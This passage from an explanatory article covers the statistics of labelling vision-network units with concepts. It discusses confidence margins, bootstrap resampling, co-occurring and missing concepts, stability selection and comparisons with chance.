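The program doesn't fix the name in advance, though. It picks the highest score from a list of |C| concepts. The chance that at least one of the scores is off by r is at most |C| times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for r gives a margin that holds for all the names at once:

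$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here n_eff is the number of images that count towards the score. For accuracy, this includes all images, and for IoU, it includes only those that contain the concept or activate the unit. For AUC, also called AUROC, n_eff is nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images with the concept.

Suppose the list has 1,197 concepts, about as many as Broden has, and the collection has 10,000 independent images. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm is about 10.8. A unit fires on 50 images and a concept appears in 40. These counts share 10 images, so 80 images activate the unit, contain the concept, or do both.

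| Score | Images that count | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| IoU | 80 | 0.26 |
| Precision | 50 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 40 | 0.37 |
| AUC | 10,000 × 0.004 × 0.996 ≈ 40 | 0.37 |

The measured IoU is 10/80, or 0.125, so the true value could be from 0 to about 0.38. The program may pick a name whose true IoU is up to 0.52, or twice the margin r, below that of the best name on the list, because the chosen name's score may be too high by r while the best name's score is too low by r.

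Accuracy can't separate rare concepts, so its small margin of 0.023 is no reason to prefer it. If a unit fires on 50 images, its accuracy for any concept that appears in 40 images is at least 0.991, even if the unit fires on none of those 40. A perfect overlap would raise this only to 0.999. The accuracies for all the rare concepts therefore differ by less than the margin.

Lengthening the list from 1,197 concepts to 20,000 words raises the margin for IoU only from 0.26 to 0.29. The number of images matters more, and halving the margin takes four times as many images.

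For rare concepts, a score's error also depends on which images the score is calculated from. Yan and colleagues simulated a unit that fires on 5% of images and a concept that appears in 0.1%, and found much larger errors in AUC and recall than in precision and IoU. In 10,000 images, recall would be calculated from only the ten that contain the concept, while precision would be calculated from the 500 on which the unit fires.

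These margins assume a finite list, independent images and a score between 0 and 1, the last of which Yan and colleagues add on their project page. They also tend to overstate the error, because they must hold for every name on the list and for any distribution of images. For one name fixed in advance, the usual standard error of an IoU of 10/80 is about 0.04. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing scores and collection sizes than as an error bar for a particular unit.

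### Why pixels are not independent samples

Network Dissection calculates IoU from pixels, so its sample may seem much larger than 80 images. With 10,000 counted pixels per image, there would be 800,000 pixels, and treating each as an independent sample would shrink the margin from 0.26 to 0.0026.

Treating each pixel as an independent observation would be badly overconfident. A fifth-layer unit in AlexNet has only 36 values per photograph, and interpolation fills in the rest. The labels of nearby pixels are also correlated, since a pixel in the middle of a lamp is surrounded by other lamp pixels. If the unit misses a lamp because of an unusual shade, that one mistake counts as thousands of missed pixels.

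Counting photographs is safer, but even photographs may not be independent, for instance if several show the same room or come from the same video.

### Resampling the photographs

A simpler way to find out how much a name depends on the particular photographs is to draw them again. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method:

1. Draw as many photographs as the collection contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
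2. Run the naming method on this new collection and record the unit's name.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each name wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent name, add names to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The study compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect, which matches the images that most activate a neuron to words. The table shows how often the runs produced the most frequent name, and how many names it took on average to cover 90% of the runs.

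| Network | Network Dissection: top name | CLIP-Dissect: top name | Network Dissection: names | CLIP-Dissect: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| Vision transformer | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection was more stable. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because it uses the location of the response. But the order reverses on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so using location doesn't guarantee stability.

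Stable names can still be wrong. A method that named every unit "brown" would be perfectly stable. A method can also look unstable when nothing important has changed, for example if it alternates between "hen" and "chicken" for the same unit.

The resampling also guarantees that the set of names probably contains the right one, provided that the right concept is on the list and its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin. If the margin is large enough, each run is likely to pick the right name. That name is missing from the set only if it wins five or fewer runs out of 100, which is then very unlikely.

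The second assumption is hard to meet. In the example with 80 images, the lead in IoU would have to be 0.52 to keep the chance of error in a single run below 5%. The best unit in MIT CSAIL's list had an IoU of only 0.19, measured on pixels. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as separate experiments, but they all reuse the same photographs. If a collection has few horses, nearly all of its resamples will too, and a unit like 239 could be labeled "pool table" every time.

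### Concepts that always appear together

In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties appear almost only on men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on such photographs in which the directions trained for "beard" and "necktie" were nearly the same. Altering generated pictures with the necktie direction also added moustaches. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such directions entangled, because a direction named for one concept also represents another. Any measurement of how much the network relies on neckties will then include some of the effect of beards.

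If two concepts usually appear together, only a few probe images may help decide which one a unit should be named after. Suppose that, among 10,000 photographs, 400 show a wheel, 400 show a road and 380 show both. A unit that fires on exactly the photographs with roads has an IoU of 1 for "road" and 380/420, or 0.90, for "wheel". If it fires on a random half of the photographs with roads, the scores are typically 0.50 and 0.46. Only the 40 photographs that show one without the other can distinguish the two names, and there would be no such photographs if wheels and roads always appeared together.

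The correlation between wheels and roads in this example is 0.95. In tests with concepts in text, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that trained classifiers identified concepts reliably up to a correlation of about 0.5 and less reliably above that. The threshold may well differ for images.

The collection needs photographs of wheels away from roads, such as bicycles in a shop, and of roads without wheels. More photographs of traffic would hardly help. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. This is sensible for describing how a unit usually behaves, but such images will often contain the same pairs of concepts as the training images.

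Editing can supply photographs that the collection lacks. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of photographs to find the connections in a vision transformer that matter for a class. Each pair consists of an intact photograph and a copy in which a program has replaced the main object with a plausible background. A unit that responds to roads should respond about equally to both versions of a photograph of a car, while a wheel unit should respond only to the intact one. To distinguish a wheel unit from a car unit, the program would have to remove only the wheels, and the result might look so odd that the unit reacts to the editing.

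### Concepts missing from the list

If "road" isn't on the list, the program will name the road unit "wheel", with an IoU of 0.90. All 100 resamples will probably give the same name, and a larger collection will only make the wrong name look more certain. The margins above compare a name with the best name on the list, which may still describe the unit poorly.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that labelled data can reveal only concepts that people were already looking for. Drawing the outlines with a segmentation model, as La Rosa and Gilpin do, makes it much easier to add concepts to the list, but somebody still has to think of them.

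The mistakes can suggest what is missing. In the example, the unit fires on 20 photographs without a wheel, and all 20 show a road. It is therefore useful to check the firings that a name doesn't explain, especially if they include both weak and strong activations.

Adding every conceivable name may introduce concepts that the network can barely recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and found that many concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, each of which was harder to recognise than a bathroom. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. This is another reason to check, before selecting a group of neurons, whether a classifier that uses the whole layer can detect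 the concept.

### A checking procedure for groups

A search for a group has even more chances to be lucky than a search for a name. The following procedure combines the precautions that these problems call for:

1. Divide the photographs into two sets, keeping pictures of the same room or from the same video together.
2. Run the search on many random halves of the first set, and count how often it selects each unit.
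3. Keep the units that recur, and fix their thresholds and weights.
4. Score this group once on the second set.
5. Score random groups of the same size, and about as active, on the second set.
6. Score the group on photographs from a different source.

Measuring the chosen group's IoU on a second set of photographs gives a smaller margin. Suppose 1,000 photographs in each set contain a wheel or activate the group. If the search picks the best of the roughly 10²⁵ groups of 16 in a layer of 256 units, the margin is 0.17 on the photographs used to choose it. The margin on the second set is 0.04, because the group was fixed before that set was used. The genetic search for part detectors did not use a second set.

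### Which members recur

The second step follows Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, who developed it for problems such as finding the genes that affect how much vitamin a bacterium produces. They repeat a selection on random halves of the data and keep whatever it selects in at least a share π of the runs. If each run selects q of p candidates on average, the expected number of irrelevant ones among those kept is at most

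$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With 16 units selected from 256 and π = 0.9, this is 256 / (0.8 × 256), or 1.25 units. With π = 0.6, it is 5 units.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on data in which they had scrambled all but six of 4,088 genes. An ordinary selection tuned for prediction included 14 scrambled genes. With resampling, the first four genes selected were all unscrambled, and a version with more randomness selected all six unscrambled genes before any scrambled one.

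The bound assumes that the selection does at least as well as guessing and that all irrelevant candidates behave alike. Irrelevant units in a network don't behave alike, since a search for wheels is more likely to pick a road unit by mistake than a fur unit. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) instead limits the expected number of selected candidates that the original method would rarely pick, so it doesn't have to define which candidates are irrelevant.

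Here is what 100 runs of a search for wheel units might return:

| Unit | Responds to | Runs that select it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wheels from the side | 98 | Keep |
| B | Wheels at an angle | 93 | Keep |
| C | Spoked wheels | 55 | Keep C or D |
| D | Spoked wheels, in the same photographs as C | 45 | Keep C or D |
| E | Roads | 96 | Keep, wrongly |
| F | Fur | 7 | Drop |

A plain cut-off of 90 would drop both C and D, because the search needs only one of them and sometimes picks C, sometimes D. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can also count how often at least one member of a related set is selected. For C and D, that is every time. Unit E passes the cut-off because the photographs of wheels nearly always show a road, and resampling the same photographs can't change that.

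Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, applied a similar procedure to groups of channels for 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, they drew 1,000 random subsamples of its photographs, leaving out each photograph with a probability of 0.6, and kept the channels that a standard ranking selected in more than 95% of the subsamples. At this setting, the selection provably stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces only one photograph. Larger collections allow guarantees that cover more changes.

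For "digital watch", the channels that recurred responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. In a ResNet-101, the stable groups used 34% of the channels and recognised 95% of the photographs of their class when all other channels were set to zero. Ordinary groups recognised at most 83%, using 70% of the channels.

However, these accuracies count only photographs of the group's own class. A group that made the network label every photograph "digital watch" would score 100% for that class. The whole network scored only 78%, so the smaller groups may score well partly because they leave out evidence for other classes. Testing them on photographs of other classes would show how much this contributes.

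### Comparing with chance and with new photographs

The score on the second set needs a baseline, such as the scores of random groups. Suppose the wheel group has an IoU of 0.33 on that set, and none of 999 random groups scores as high. If the wheel group were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

Comparing the chosen units with random groups shows whether they are better than arbitrary ones, but not what the search can find by chance. To estimate that, one can shuffle the wheel labels among the photographs and repeat the whole search. The outlines from each photograph should stay together, because shuffling individual pixels would wrongly treat the pixels as independent.

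*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparisons with altered networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The correction removes this kind of error, but some results are well above chance and still no better than those from a network with random weights, as with the face units found in untrained networks. Comparing with a fully randomised network shows whether the result depends on training. Randomising one block of layers shows whether it depends on that block, and rotating a layer shows whether it depends on the individual units.

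The last step, testing on photographs from a different source, is the most likely to expose unit E. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) named 64 units using one collection and then checked the names on new pictures from Google Images. Thirty-two units fired on at least 80% of the new pictures of their named concept, and 29 of these also responded significantly more strongly to those pictures than to others. But the unit for snowy mountains fired on 53% of the pictures of other things, as well as 95% of the new pictures of snowy mountains.
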